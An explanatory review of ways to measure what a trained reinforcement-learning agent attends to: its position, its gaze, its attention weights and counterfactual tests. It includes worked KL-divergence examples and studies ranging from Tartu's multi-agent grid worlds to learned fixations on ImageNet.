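# How to Tell What a Learned Agent Is Attending To: Position, Gaze and Other Measures

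## What it means to ask what an agent attends to

A learned agent is a program that acquired its behaviour through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned agents play video games, steer simulated robots and find their way through mazes. Researchers often want to know what an agent is attending to, meaning which part of the scene matters to what it is doing now. There are at least five definitions of attention, and they can give different answers for the same agent at the same moment. "Focus" is the neutral word for whatever an agent attends to under any of these definitions.

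### The agent and its view

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be an image or a grid of cells, and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives the next observation and sometimes a reward. The policy is the function that turns observations into probabilities over actions, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects more total reward.

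Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the reward still to come if the agent keeps following its current policy. Distant rewards usually count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away. A part of the scene can raise or lower the value estimate without changing which action the agent takes, so the parts that affect the value estimate can differ from those that affect the policy.

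Researchers often test agents in grid worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular library of them. Each tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent has seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done), and by default it earns a reward only when it completes its mission.

The field of view is the part of the environment that the observation covers, and in Minigrid the experimenter sets it. In a lava-crossing task on the *Action Bonus* page of the Farama Foundation's Minigrid documentation, the default window covers 7 × 7 cells of an 11 × 11 board. An agent that receives the whole board can in principle plan its route from the first step, but an agent with a window has to remember what it has seen. A single view may also fit several places. Murphy gives the example of an image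 of a door that could come from several spots in a maze, each of which calls for a different action. Such an agent therefore often keeps an internal state, a running record of what it has received so far, and its policy uses both that record and the latest observation.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) notes that switching from the window to the whole board changes the coordinates as well as the amount the agent receives. In the window, a cell's position is relative to the agent, such as three tiles ahead and one to the left. On the full board, every cell stays in place while the agent moves. "The agent attends to the top middle cell" therefore refers to a direction of travel in the window but to a fixed spot in the room on the full board.

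Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) found in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* that the choice of view can also affect what an agent learns. Their agents practised lifting ten objects but putting only three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there. Agents that received a full 9 × 9 grid from above succeeded on 40% of test trials, while agents with a 5 × 5 window centred on themselves succeeded on 60%, even though the window made the training task harder. Each condition had only five agents, and the experimenters shrank and recentred the view at the same time, so this comparison can't show which change helped.

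### Attention in psychology

*The challenges of joint attention* (Kaplan and Hafner, 2006) defines attention as a process, extended in time, by which an agent concentrates on some features of its environment "to the (relative) exclusion of others". What a person attends to depends on two kinds of influence. A loud noise, or one pink ball in a box of blue ones, can draw attention without any effort by the agent, which psychologists call bottom-up attention. In top-down attention, the agent's current activity directs attention towards whatever is relevant to that activity.

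Attention can be overt, when the eyes or a machine's sensor move towards something, or covert, when attention shifts without that movement. In experiments dating from the 1970s, people keep their eyes on a central point while a cue, such as an arrow, indicates where a target will probably appear. They do better when the arrow is right and worse when it is wrong, even though their eyes don't move. Gaze is therefore an incomplete clue to human attention.

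Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* offers a sufficient condition for attention that could be applied to a bee or a program: if a subject selects something to guide its response, the subject attends to it. Wu argues that psychologists already build their experiments on this principle. It also explains why they credit bees with attention. Bees can respond selectively to a location, though they have no neocortex, the part of the brain that most research on primate attention examines.

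Although the condition does not mention neurons, applying it to learned agents needs further argument, because Wu is talking about mental selection by a subject, and a sceptic will deny that a trained policy is a subject at all. Still, the condition supports a reasonable requirement that whatever a researcher calls the agent's focus should make some difference to what the agent does.

### The same word inside a network

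In a neural network, "attention" means computing a set of numbers, the attention weights, that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, depend on attention, and some reinforcement-learning agents also use it. An attention map shows the weights laid out over the image or grid.

Researchers disagree about whether this is attention in the psychologist's sense. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024), a review of human attention and Transformers, finds that both process context selectively but differ in capacity limits, pathways and the role of intention. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) adds a structural difference. In the brain's top-down attention, higher regions send signals that modulate the sensory areas, while attention in machine learning has no such separation. However, the paper says that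 bottom-up attention might count as a restricted variant of the network computation.

The 2023 thesis *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* argues that attention in Transformers does not drive active perception, whereas human attention helps guide what a person perceives next. This criticism seems fair for a network that classifies still pictures. It applies less to an agent that moves, because the agent's attention weights help determine its action, which changes its next observation.

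The dispute is unlikely to end soon, because psychologists and neuroscientists still argue over how to define attention in people. In practice, it is enough to treat attention weights as one possible measure of an agent's focus, which may not agree with the others.

### A corridor with five answers

Suppose an agent is carrying a key along a corridor towards a locked door. It observes a 7 × 7 window of tiles centred on itself, and the door is ten tiles ahead, outside the window. An enemy is moving about beside the path, two tiles ahead. Every observation includes a score counter in the corner. The agent can also turn a narrow sensor to see one tile more sharply, and the sensor is currently facing an empty floor tile.

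| Definition | What a researcher examines | A possible answer in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Positional attention | The agent's own location | The tile it stands on |
| Gaze | The direction of the sensor | The empty floor tile |
| Attention weights | Numbers inside the network | The score counter, if its cell has the largest weight |
| Dependence of the action | What the policy does when something is missing | The enemy and the key, if removing either changes the action |
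| Goal-directed attention | The goal the agent is pursuing | The door |

These answers are all possible, and we can only find out which of them hold for a given agent by measuring. In another trained network, the largest weight might fall on the enemy, and then the weights and the dependence test would partly agree. We also can't assume that the enemy affects the agent's action just because it would matter to a person, since the agent may have learned to walk straight past enemies.

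The measurements also differ in difficulty. An observer can read the agent's tile and the direction of its sensor directly from the simulator. Finding the weights requires looking inside the network. Testing dependence requires running the policy again on an altered scene, which yields a counterfactual, meaning what the agent would have done had one thing been different. Researchers often summarise these results in a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output, computed from outside the policy.

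The door is the awkward case because it is not in the current observation, so neither an attention map nor a saliency map drawn over that observation can mark it. It can influence the agent only through memory, a written mission, or habits from training. A researcher has to infer from behaviour that the agent is attending to the door, and an agent that has merely learned to keep going forward in corridors would behave in much the same way up to this point.

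### Putting a number on a change

Suppose the corridor agent has only two actions, moving forward and waiting. With the enemy in view, its policy gives each a probability of 0.5. When a researcher erases the enemy from the observation, the probability of moving forward rises to 0.9 and the probability of waiting falls to 0.1. How big is that change?

Call the original distribution P and the new one Q. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

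KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log₂( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over the actions a. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the example, it is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so anyone who reports a figure has to state the direction. In the other direction, KL(Q ‖ P), the figure here is about 0.53 bits. The divergence can also be infinite, as KL(P ‖ Q) would be if erasing the enemy had reduced the probability of waiting to zero.

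The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M. Here M gives 0.7 to moving forward and 0.3 to waiting:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The two terms are about 0.126 and 0.168 bits, and their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.15 bits. It is the same whichever distribution comes first and, with logarithms to base 2, never exceeds 1.

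Now suppose the researcher puts the enemy back and erases the score counter, and the probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.5. Both divergences are then zero, even if the counter's cell had the largest attention weight in the network. The same arithmetic can measure how far apart two maps are, such as an agent's attention map and a map of where human players looked, provided the values in each map add up to one.

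### Acting correctly for the wrong reason

It is useful to check what an agent attends to even when it plays well, because a policy can score highly while relying on the wrong thing, and such a policy can fail badly when the scene changes.

The clearest case comes from Pong, a video game in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that scored well. Importance maps, a form of saliency map, highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is about what a human player would watch. But the researchers also built agents that follow a readable decision tree, and the tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the enemy's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height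 and the ball's height are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it go on playing, the readable agents and the ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play.

A missing paddle makes the picture strange, which could confuse any network. A second variant of the game avoids this by leaving the enemy visible but freezing its paddle while the ball travels towards the agent, which breaks the link between paddle and ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that altering the enemy's behaviour also lowers performance. They also tested agents and people on changed versions of 15 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. People improved on 13 of the 15, while even agents trained with IMPALA, the deep learning method that held up best, lost more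 than half of their performance on 10. The human results make it unlikely that the agents did worse because the new versions were harder, but a drop in score does not by itself identify what an agent had been relying on.

The score counter in the corridor also has a real counterpart. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward through the level. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, whose readings rise as the agent progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target score in training. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose by about a tenth, from 1052 to 1141 for one network design and from 1130 to 1250 for another.

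## Attention as the agent's own position

In the corridor, the simplest measure was positional attention, which assumes that the agent attends to the tile it stands on. This is more useful as a working assumption than as a theory of attention, and Corcoll, Makkeh and colleagues (2019) openly adopted it in *Attention manipulation in reinforcement learning agents*. The group, at Tartu University in Estonia, wanted to know whether one learned agent can redirect another's attention, an ability that Kaplan and Hafner list among the prerequisites for joint attention. To detect a redirection, they first needed a way to locate an agent's attention.

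### Two small worlds with signals

Corcoll and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two grid worlds. One of them, Mining World, has a 6 × 6 board, of which each agent observes 3 × 3 cells. The agents dig up two kinds of resource and carry them to a shared storage point, where the stock of each kind falls steadily. A mine releases a resource with a probability of 0.01 per step. Both agents earn 0.1 for every step the stocks stay above zero, and an agent earns another 0.1 for each resource it unloads. The reward is higher if both unload at the same time, which is hard to arrange because mines release resources at random and each agent observes only a quarter of the board.

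Fort World has a 10 × 10 board and a 4 × 4 view. Two agents gather food at four points and defend a fort. Enemies appear with a probability of 0.015 per step and can destroy the fort in twenty steps. An enemy dies after a fixed number of attacks, so two defenders kill it sooner than one. Both agents die if the fort is destroyed or the food runs out.

The environment generates the signals. It switches one on when an agent's basket is full in Mining World, or when an agent sees an enemy in Fort World, and the other agent receives the signal as an extra input. The researchers chose this arrangement to keep the setting under control, and they list it as a limitation. "Manipulation" is a loose term here, because the agents can learn how to respond to signals but never decide to send them.

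The network is small, with 32 units in each layer. A three-layer module processes the grid, and a two-layer module processes the signal and other facts, such as the stock levels. A final layer produces the value estimate and one of six actions: left, right, up, down, stay or attack. The researchers trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The layers keep no internal state between steps, so an agent's action depends only on what it receives at that step.

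Signals helped in both worlds. In Mining World, agents with signals unloaded together more often than agents without them. In Fort World, agents with signals learned to defeat enemies and collect food earlier in training, and they also survived longer at that stage. In one illustrated episode, an agent sees an enemy approach the fort, the signal goes on, and the second agent comes to help strike the enemy.

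A Fort World agent observes 16 of 100 cells, so a signal that an enemy has appeared elsewhere is useful, and agents with more useful information tend to do better. This is true whatever one's view of attention. Corcoll, Makkeh and colleagues similarly argue, on a poster with the same title as the paper, that collective reward is a poor measure of attention manipulation because other factors can affect it. They wanted a number that would isolate the effect of the signal.

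### Measuring the effect of a signal

Their number answers a counterfactual question: would the receiver have acted in the same way if the other agent had not sent the signal? Let P be the receiver's distribution over actions given its observation and the signal it actually received. Let Q be its distribution given the same observation and a different signal. The measure of attention manipulation is then the KL divergence between them:

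AM = KL(P ‖ Q)

Suppose a Fort World agent is gathering food when the signal goes on. With the signal, the probability that it goes to the fort is 0.8. When a researcher runs the policy again on the same observation with the signal off, the probability is 0.2. Grouping everything else the agent might do into one alternative gives

AM = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.6 · ln 4 ≈ 0.83 nats

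A nat is the unit you get from using natural logarithms, and 0.83 nats is 1.2 bits. Fort World has no "go to the fort" action. The policy chooses one step at a time, so a real calculation would instead use, for example, a step to the left when the fort is on the left.

Corcoll and colleagues took the measure from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who had used it for training. At each step, their method pays an agent an extra reward according to how much its action changes what other agents do. If agent k has taken an action and agent j responds, the reward is

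KL( p(j's action | k's actual action) ‖ p(j's action) )

summed over all the other agents j. Both distributions also take j's own observation and internal state as given. The second distribution is an average over all the actions k might have taken, weighted by how probable each was. It represents what j would do if it took no account of k's choice. Averaged over many steps, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

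In a small test world, one agent could either open a box that trapped another agent or keep collecting apples. Agents rewarded only for collecting apples never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. In two harder games, where five agents share a limited supply of apples, groups trained with the influence reward eventually collected more than groups without it. Jaques and colleagues do not describe any of this as attention, and they warn that an agent may be able to influence another in non-cooperative ways.

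Corcoll and colleagues changed the average. Where Jaques and colleagues include the action that k really took, the Tartu formula leaves out the signal that the sender really sent:

Q(a) = Σ p(a | s, o_receiver) · p(s | o_sender), summed over every signal value s except the actual one

Leaving the actual signal out of the average suits the question, which is what would have happened if the signal had been different. It also changes the result, so figures from the two formulas are not comparable. Suppose that in the Fort World example the signal is on half the time. An average that includes the actual signal puts the probability of going to the fort at 0.5, and the divergence is about 0.19 nats instead of 0.83.

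As printed, though, the formula does not make Q a probability distribution. The weights p(s | o_sender) add up to one over all the signal values, but the formula leaves out the actual signal, so the remaining weights add up to less than one. If the actual signal has a probability of 0.5, the remaining weights add up to 0.5, and the measure is too high by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A signal that the receiver ignored completely would then score 0.69 instead of zero. Dividing Q by one minus the probability of the actual signal renormalises it.

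Even that is not enough in these two worlds, because the environment always switches the signal on when the sender sees an enemy. Given the sender's observation, the signal being off has a probability of zero, so renormalising would mean dividing zero by zero. Since the signal is either on or off, it makes sense to drop the weights and compare the policy with the signal on against the policy with it off, as in the worked example.

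In Mining World the measure gave higher values for agents trained with signals than for agents that did not use them. This is a useful check on the calculation, but the result was expected, since an agent that does not use a signal has little reason to change its behaviour when the signal changes. More surprisingly, one agent in a pair consistently influenced the other more often than it was influenced. Corcoll and colleagues suggest that one agent tends to follow the other's lead. Another possibility is that the agents had divided the work, so that one filled its basket more often and triggered more signals.

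### From a change of action to a change of attention

The measure detects a change in the receiver's next action. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) developed a close variant at about the same time as Jaques and colleagues, in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They interpreted it as a test of whether an agent responds to messages at all, which they call positive listening.

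Their experiments also show why the counterfactual matters. The researchers trained agents on simple two-player games with a message channel, and the agents' messages came to predict their own next moves. But in 89% of the smallest games, changing a message had almost no effect on the other player. The link between messages and moves was just as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery. Someone who looked only at correlations would have concluded that the agents were communicating.

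So the calculation is a sound measure of influence at the next step. To call it a measure of attention, we also need Corcoll and colleagues' premise that, for their agents, "attention locus and location are in one-to-one correspondence". The argument is then that the signal changes the receiver's action, the action changes where the receiver goes, and we can infer what the receiver is attending to from where it is.

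The premise is unclear. If the "attention locus" is a tile, the correspondence holds by definition, and "attention" is just another word for location. If it is a task, such as defending or collecting, the premise is a claim about the world, but it is false as stated, because Fort World's four food points all serve the same task. The weaker premise that each place has only one task would be enough for the argument. An observer could then infer the task from the place even if several places shared a task.

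Even if we grant the weaker premise, the measure does not quite match the definition. Two of the six actions, staying and attacking, leave the agent where it is. If a signal makes an agent at the fort stop waiting and start attacking, the measure may be large even though the agent's location, and so its positional attention, has not changed.

The opposite error is possible too. Suppose the fort and the nearest food are both to the left of the receiver. The receiver would step left for either, so a signal that sends it to the fort instead of the food leaves its next action unchanged, and the measure is zero. The difference appears only some steps later, when the receiver walks past the food. The poster acknowledges this problem and proposes extending the measure to cover delayed effects.

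The measure also ignores the direction of a change. If the signal lowered the probability of going to the fort from 0.8 to 0.2, the result would again be 0.83 nats, although the signal would now drive the defender away. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object to the influence reward because KL divergence does not capture how the distribution of actions changed. This matters less for a measure of attention than for a reward, since turning away from something is also a shift of attention. But a high value is not evidence that the two agents have ended up attending to the same thing.

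If attention is location, the natural way to measure a signal's effect is to compare where the receiver ends up several steps later with and without the signal. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a different purpose. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict the future states of an agent's teammates, first with the action the agent took and then with alternatives, and measures how far apart the predictions are over several steps. In one of its examples, an agent gives way to a teammate, which has little immediate effect but lets the teammate reach a better position later. A one-step measure can miss this effect.

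### The case for using position

An observer can read the agent's position from the board without access to the network, so the method is the same for any kind of policy. It also has no settings to choose, whereas a saliency map depends on decisions about what to alter and how.

Another agent can also use an agent's position to tell what it is attending to, provided that agent is in its field of view. Jaques and colleagues describe an agent, trained with the influence reward, that moved only when it was pursuing an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent's action probabilities changed. The movement was informative because the first agent, unlike the others, stood still while it waited.

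A small field of view also limits how wrong position can be. If a 3 × 3 window is centred on the agent, everything on the visible part of the board is within one tile of it, counting diagonals, so the agent's own tile is close to whatever it is responding to there. Signals and stock levels are exceptions because they carry information from elsewhere. An agent that observes a whole 11 × 11 board may be responding to something ten tiles away. The small field of view therefore makes Mining World a favourable setting for the definition. Having few tasks also helps, since an agent beside a mine is probably there to dig.

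An observer can learn more from a record of positions over time than from a single tile. Research on goal recognition, in which an observer infers what another agent is trying to reach, often relies on little else. In the grid world of *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an observer must work out which of several marked cells an actor is heading for, and the only relevant facts about each agent are its grid position and the direction it faces. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes a network that infers an agent's destination on maps from the video game StarCraft, using the cells the agent has visited so far. These results only partly support treating an agent's position as its attention, because the observer uses the positions as evidence for a goal that is usually a cell where the agent is not standing.

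### Where position fails

The positional definition fails most often when an agent travels. A Fort World agent that crosses eight tiles on its way to the fort has eight different foci in a row by this definition, although it is doing one thing throughout. Counting only the places where the agent stops creates two other problems. An agent may stop because another agent is in its way, and the researcher would learn what it was attending to only after it arrived, which is too late for a measure meant to detect the moment when a signal redirects it.

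An agent can also respond to something at a distance. Fort World depends on this, because the signal goes on when an agent sees an enemy, even if the enemy is not on the agent's tile. The clearest evidence comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

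The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, many of them well away from the agent's square. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent by altering these internal plans, which shows that the plans affected what it did. When a planned route is well away from the agent, the agent's position is a poor guide to what the network is working on.

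Sometimes one place serves two tasks. In Mining World, an agent standing at the storage point may be unloading, or it may be waiting there for its partner so that they can unload together. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. A trained agent ran to the far right and collected the coin. However many of its positions were recorded in these levels, they could not show whether it was going for the coin or for the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

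Finally, some agents have no single position. A program that plays Go places stones on a board but is not itself anywhere on it. Its latest move is a poor substitute for a position, because it records what the agent has just done, and the next move may be on the other side of the board. A program that commands an army in a strategy game has dozens of units in different places, and there is no reason to treat any one unit's position as the program's own.

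### Comparing goals instead of actions

Corcoll and colleagues noticed several of these problems. They suggest in their poster that the measure could be more accurate if the agents modelled goals, and they ask whether the signal made the receiver change its goal and whether the two agents' goals are then aligned. P and Q in the formula would become distributions over goals, such as "collect" and "defend", rather than over actions. For the agent with the fort and the food both to its left, the measure would then register a change as soon as the signal went on, even though the agent stepped left either way. It would register no change for an agent that only went round an obstacle.

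A distribution over goals is hard to obtain because the policy only produces probabilities for its six actions. One option is to infer the goal from behaviour. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a method using KL divergence identified the goal correctly every time in three test environments. However, the observer in those tests had the agent's complete and optimal sequence of actions, which averaged between 8 and 12 steps. A measure of attention manipulation needs an answer at the step when the signal arrives, and after one step several goals will often fit equally well. The other option is to build agents that represent their goals explicitly. Researchers could then read the goals directly, but they could no longer apply the measure to any agent from the outside.

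Members of the group later turned to other questions and other measures of attention. *Did I do that?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) uses counterfactuals to identify which effects on the environment an agent controls. *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) still studies attention, but compares agents' attention weights instead of their positions.

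The poster also suggests measuring gaze instead, as in humans ("attention is positional but ideally we would use gaze"). Gaze would show what the guard is watching from a distance, and it would distinguish two agents that stand in the same place but look at different things. The Tartu agents had no gaze to measure, because none of their six actions turned a sensor and each agent received every cell of its view at once.

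## Attention as where the agent looks

People have to move their eyes because they see fine detail only near the centre of their view. Similarly, an artificial agent has a gaze if its sensor does not capture the whole scene in full detail and one of its actions changes what the sensor covers. The Mining World agents met only the first condition.

### View direction on a grid

Another project at Tartu came closer. *APES* (Labash, Tampuu and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid-world simulator in which each agent faces north, south, east or west. The experimenter sets the width and range of its view. Walls block movement and sight, while water blocks only movement. Agents have four actions for looking and four for moving, so they can turn their view without taking a step.

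Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the simulator for a task modelled on experiments with chimpanzees. When two chimpanzees can both reach some food, the dominant one nearly always gets it, but subordinates got more when the dominant could not see one of the pieces. In the grid version, the learned agent is the subordinate. Its reward for reaching the food is 1000 if the food is outside the dominant's view and −1000 if it is inside, with −0.1 for each step. Both animals have a long-range, 180-degree view and there are no obstacles, so the learned agent has to use the direction the dominant is facing to work out whether the food is in front of the dominant or behind it.

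The most successful agent received the scene relative to its own position and heading, and moved relative to its heading. Across all starting layouts, it took the food in 93% of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99% of the others. A linear probe on its internal activity could also detect whether the dominant saw the food. Labash and colleagues call this "level 0" perspective taking, because the agent needed thousands of episodes of the same task, while children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training.

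Networks trained only to judge whether the dominant could see the food learned faster from a fixed map, passing 90% accuracy after 4 rounds of training. With coordinates relative to the agent, they reached only about 83% after 20 rounds. But agents that also had to walk to the food did worse with the fixed map than with relative coordinates.

View direction is a poor measure of what the subordinate is attending to in this task. Every move turns the agent to face the way it is going, so its view direction mostly reflects its last move. A 180-degree view can also include both the food and the dominant, in which case the direction doesn't show which one the agent is attending to. The agent needs information about their positions relative to each other, and no single view direction corresponds to that.

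### The recurrent attention model

Gaze is more informative when the sensor is narrow. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that later systems resemble. At each step it receives a glimpse, a set of square patches centred on the same point. The smallest patch is sharp, and each of the others is twice as wide as the one before but shrunk to the same number of pixels, so detail falls off away from the centre. A recurrent network merges the glimpse into its internal state, then uses that state to choose the location of the next glimpse and to produce an action or a label for the image.

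Nobody can supply the correct fixations as training examples, so the network has to learn them by trial and reward. It draws each location at random from a distribution around its preferred point, and training then changes its parameters in proportion to

Σₜ (Rₜ − bₜ) · ∇ log π(uₜ | history)

Here uₜ is the choice at step t, Rₜ is the reward that followed it, and bₜ is the reward the network had predicted. Training makes a fixation more likely if it was followed by more reward than predicted, and less likely if it was followed by less.

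On small images of handwritten digits, a model with one random 8 × 8 glimpse got 43% of its answers wrong. With six glimpses, its error fell to 1.3%, about the same as for a network that received the whole image. On larger images cluttered with fragments of other digits, the model's error with eight glimpses was 10.8%, compared with 16.5% for a convolutional network of the period with a similar number of parameters.

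Mnih and colleagues also trained an agent to play Catch, in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. The best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time, and its gaze tracked the ball near the bottom of the screen. The agent was rewarded only for catching the ball, so it had learned to track the ball because tracking helped it make the catch.

### Playing Atari through a window

*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) gave agents a movable window on 26 Atari games. The window is a square 20, 30 or 50 pixels wide, which covers about 6%, 13% or 35% of the 84 × 84 pixel screen. At each step, a motor policy chooses the joystick move and a sensory policy places the window at one of 16 positions in a 4 × 4 grid. The two policies share the layers that process the image but have separate outputs.

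Their method, called SUGARL, adds a reward for useful views. A separate network receives two successive observations and predicts which motor action the agent took between them. If it gives the actual action a probability of p, the agent receives

r = −(1 − p)

SUGARL then scales this penalty to suit the game. Before scaling, the penalty is 0.1 for a view that makes the action obvious (p = 0.9) and 0.8 for one with p = 0.2. The penalty tends to be large when the agent's own character is outside the window, because its action is then hard to infer. SUGARL also has a short memory, which in its basic form pastes the last three windows into one picture.

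Shang and Ryoo scored the agents on a scale where 1 is the result of a standard agent that received the full screen and had the same amount of training. With one of the two learning algorithms they tried, and nothing visible outside the window, the results were:

| Agent | 20-pixel window | 30-pixel window | 50-pixel window |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUGARL | 0.424 | 0.730 | 0.785 |
| SUGARL without the reward for views | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.504 |
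| Window placed at random | 0.155 | 0.104 | 0.134 |

With the other algorithm and the 50-pixel window, SUGARL scored 0.805. Removing the reward for views lowered this to 0.421, and removing the memory as well lowered it to 0.231. An agent with the memory and a randomly placed window scored 0.367, so a gaze trained on the game's reward alone was only slightly better than a random one. Hu, Wang and colleagues report in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* that standard learning techniques similarly struggle to train robots to seek out missing information.

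Separating the two policies also helped. With a 30-pixel window, SUGARL scored 0.810. A single policy that chose among all combinations of joystick move and window position, and was trained without the extra reward, scored 0.222.

Some agents also received a blurred 20 × 20 version of the rest of the screen. With this addition, SUGARL did slightly better overall than the full-screen agent. Shang and Ryoo suggest that choosing a view filters out distractions. However, this comparison was made at one million training steps, when the full-screen agent was far from fully trained. By five million steps, the full-screen agent had reached 4.1 on the same scale, and agents with limited views were learning more slowly.

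The learned gaze differed between games. In Battle Zone it mostly stayed on the gunsight and the regions where enemies appear, a pattern Shang and Ryoo compare to human fixation. In Boxing and Freeway it ranged more widely and followed the agent's figure or another object, though not perfectly. Shang and Ryoo also computed the KL divergence between each agent's use of the 16 positions and a uniform distribution. It was above 0.5 for every agent and near the top of the range for many, which means that those agents kept the window in nearly the same place.

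If the gaze hardly moves, an observer can learn little from it about what the agent is attending to at a given moment. If the gaze follows the agent's own figure, that may be because the extra reward encourages views from which the agent's own action can be inferred. In such games, gaze could end up close to positional attention because of how the designers set the reward, regardless of what the game requires.

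The same method can steer a real viewpoint in three dimensions. In a simulated robotics benchmark, agents that controlled a movable camera did better at wiping a table and opening a door than agents with any of four hand-coded views. But for lifting and stacking blocks, agents whose camera moved with the robot's hand did at least twice as well as those with learned views.

### Learned fixations on photographs

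*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a learned gaze. The model looks at still images, so its only actions are fixations, but it learns them by trial and reward, much as the 2014 model does. It takes four glimpses of each image. The first is always at the centre, and the policy chooses the other three.

Each glimpse samples the image in a log-polar pattern, which roughly imitates the human retina. The pattern has 64 rings around the fixation point, with 64 samples on each. The rings are evenly spaced in the logarithm of their radius, so they are close together near the centre and farther apart towards the outside. In an image 224 pixels wide, 44% of the samples fall within 11 pixels of the fixation point, an area of less than 1% of the image. The outermost ring's radius equals the image's width, so even a glimpse fixated at one edge includes a few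 samples from the opposite edge.

The model stores what it extracts from each glimpse in a memory, a 64 × 64 grid aligned with the image. Information about the top left corner of the image therefore stays in the top left of the memory wherever the model looks next. One part of the network uses the memory to produce the answer. Another uses it to compute a probability for each of the 4,096 cells, and these probabilities determine the next fixation.

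The reward for a fixation is how much it reduces the error in the answer. The error is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a fixation raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the error falls from 1.61 to 0.69, and the reward is 0.92. The model rescales these rewards so that early fixations, which usually help most, do not dominate training.

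Hassler and colleagues tested the model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also trained versions on random fixations and then compared different ways of choosing where to look during the test:

| How the model was trained | Fixations during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random fixations | Random | 63.7% |
| Random fixations | A fixed triangle | 65.0% |
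| Random fixations | Those of the learned policy | 66.3% |
| Together with its own policy | Random | 63.3% |
| Together with its own policy | Its own | 68.5% |
| On whole images | None | 70.5% |

The model with its own policy scores 4.8 points higher than the one trained and tested on random fixations. Giving the second model the learned fixations closes 2.6 points of that gap. The other 2.2 points come from training the network and the policy together, which adapts the network to the kinds of glimpses the policy provides. A triangle of fixations that is the same for every image scores 1.3 points higher than random fixations, so part of the benefit comes from spreading the fixations out.

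The full-image model still does best, although it reads the same number of pixels as the four glimpses. The comparison isn't quite equal, because about a third of the samples in each glimpse repeat pixels that the glimpse has already read.

Learning where to look helps more when the important information is in one small area. In another test, the model had to identify a digit that covered about 1.6% of the picture and was surrounded by letters. Accuracy rose from 90.6% with random fixations to 99.4% with a learned policy. When the task was labeling every pixel of a photograph, a model trained on random fixations did about as well with simple fixed patterns as with learned fixations.

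### Human and learned scanpaths

A scanpath is a sequence of fixations joined by jumps called saccades. Hassler and colleagues compared their models' scanpaths with MIT1003, a set of recordings of people looking at photographs. Both people and models jump horizontally and vertically more often than diagonally, and both often reverse direction. The models also learned something like inhibition of return, the human tendency not to look back at a place just visited, even though training did not penalise them for looking twice at the same spot. The policy's preference for a spot rises until the model looks there, drops sharply afterwards and then partly recovers.

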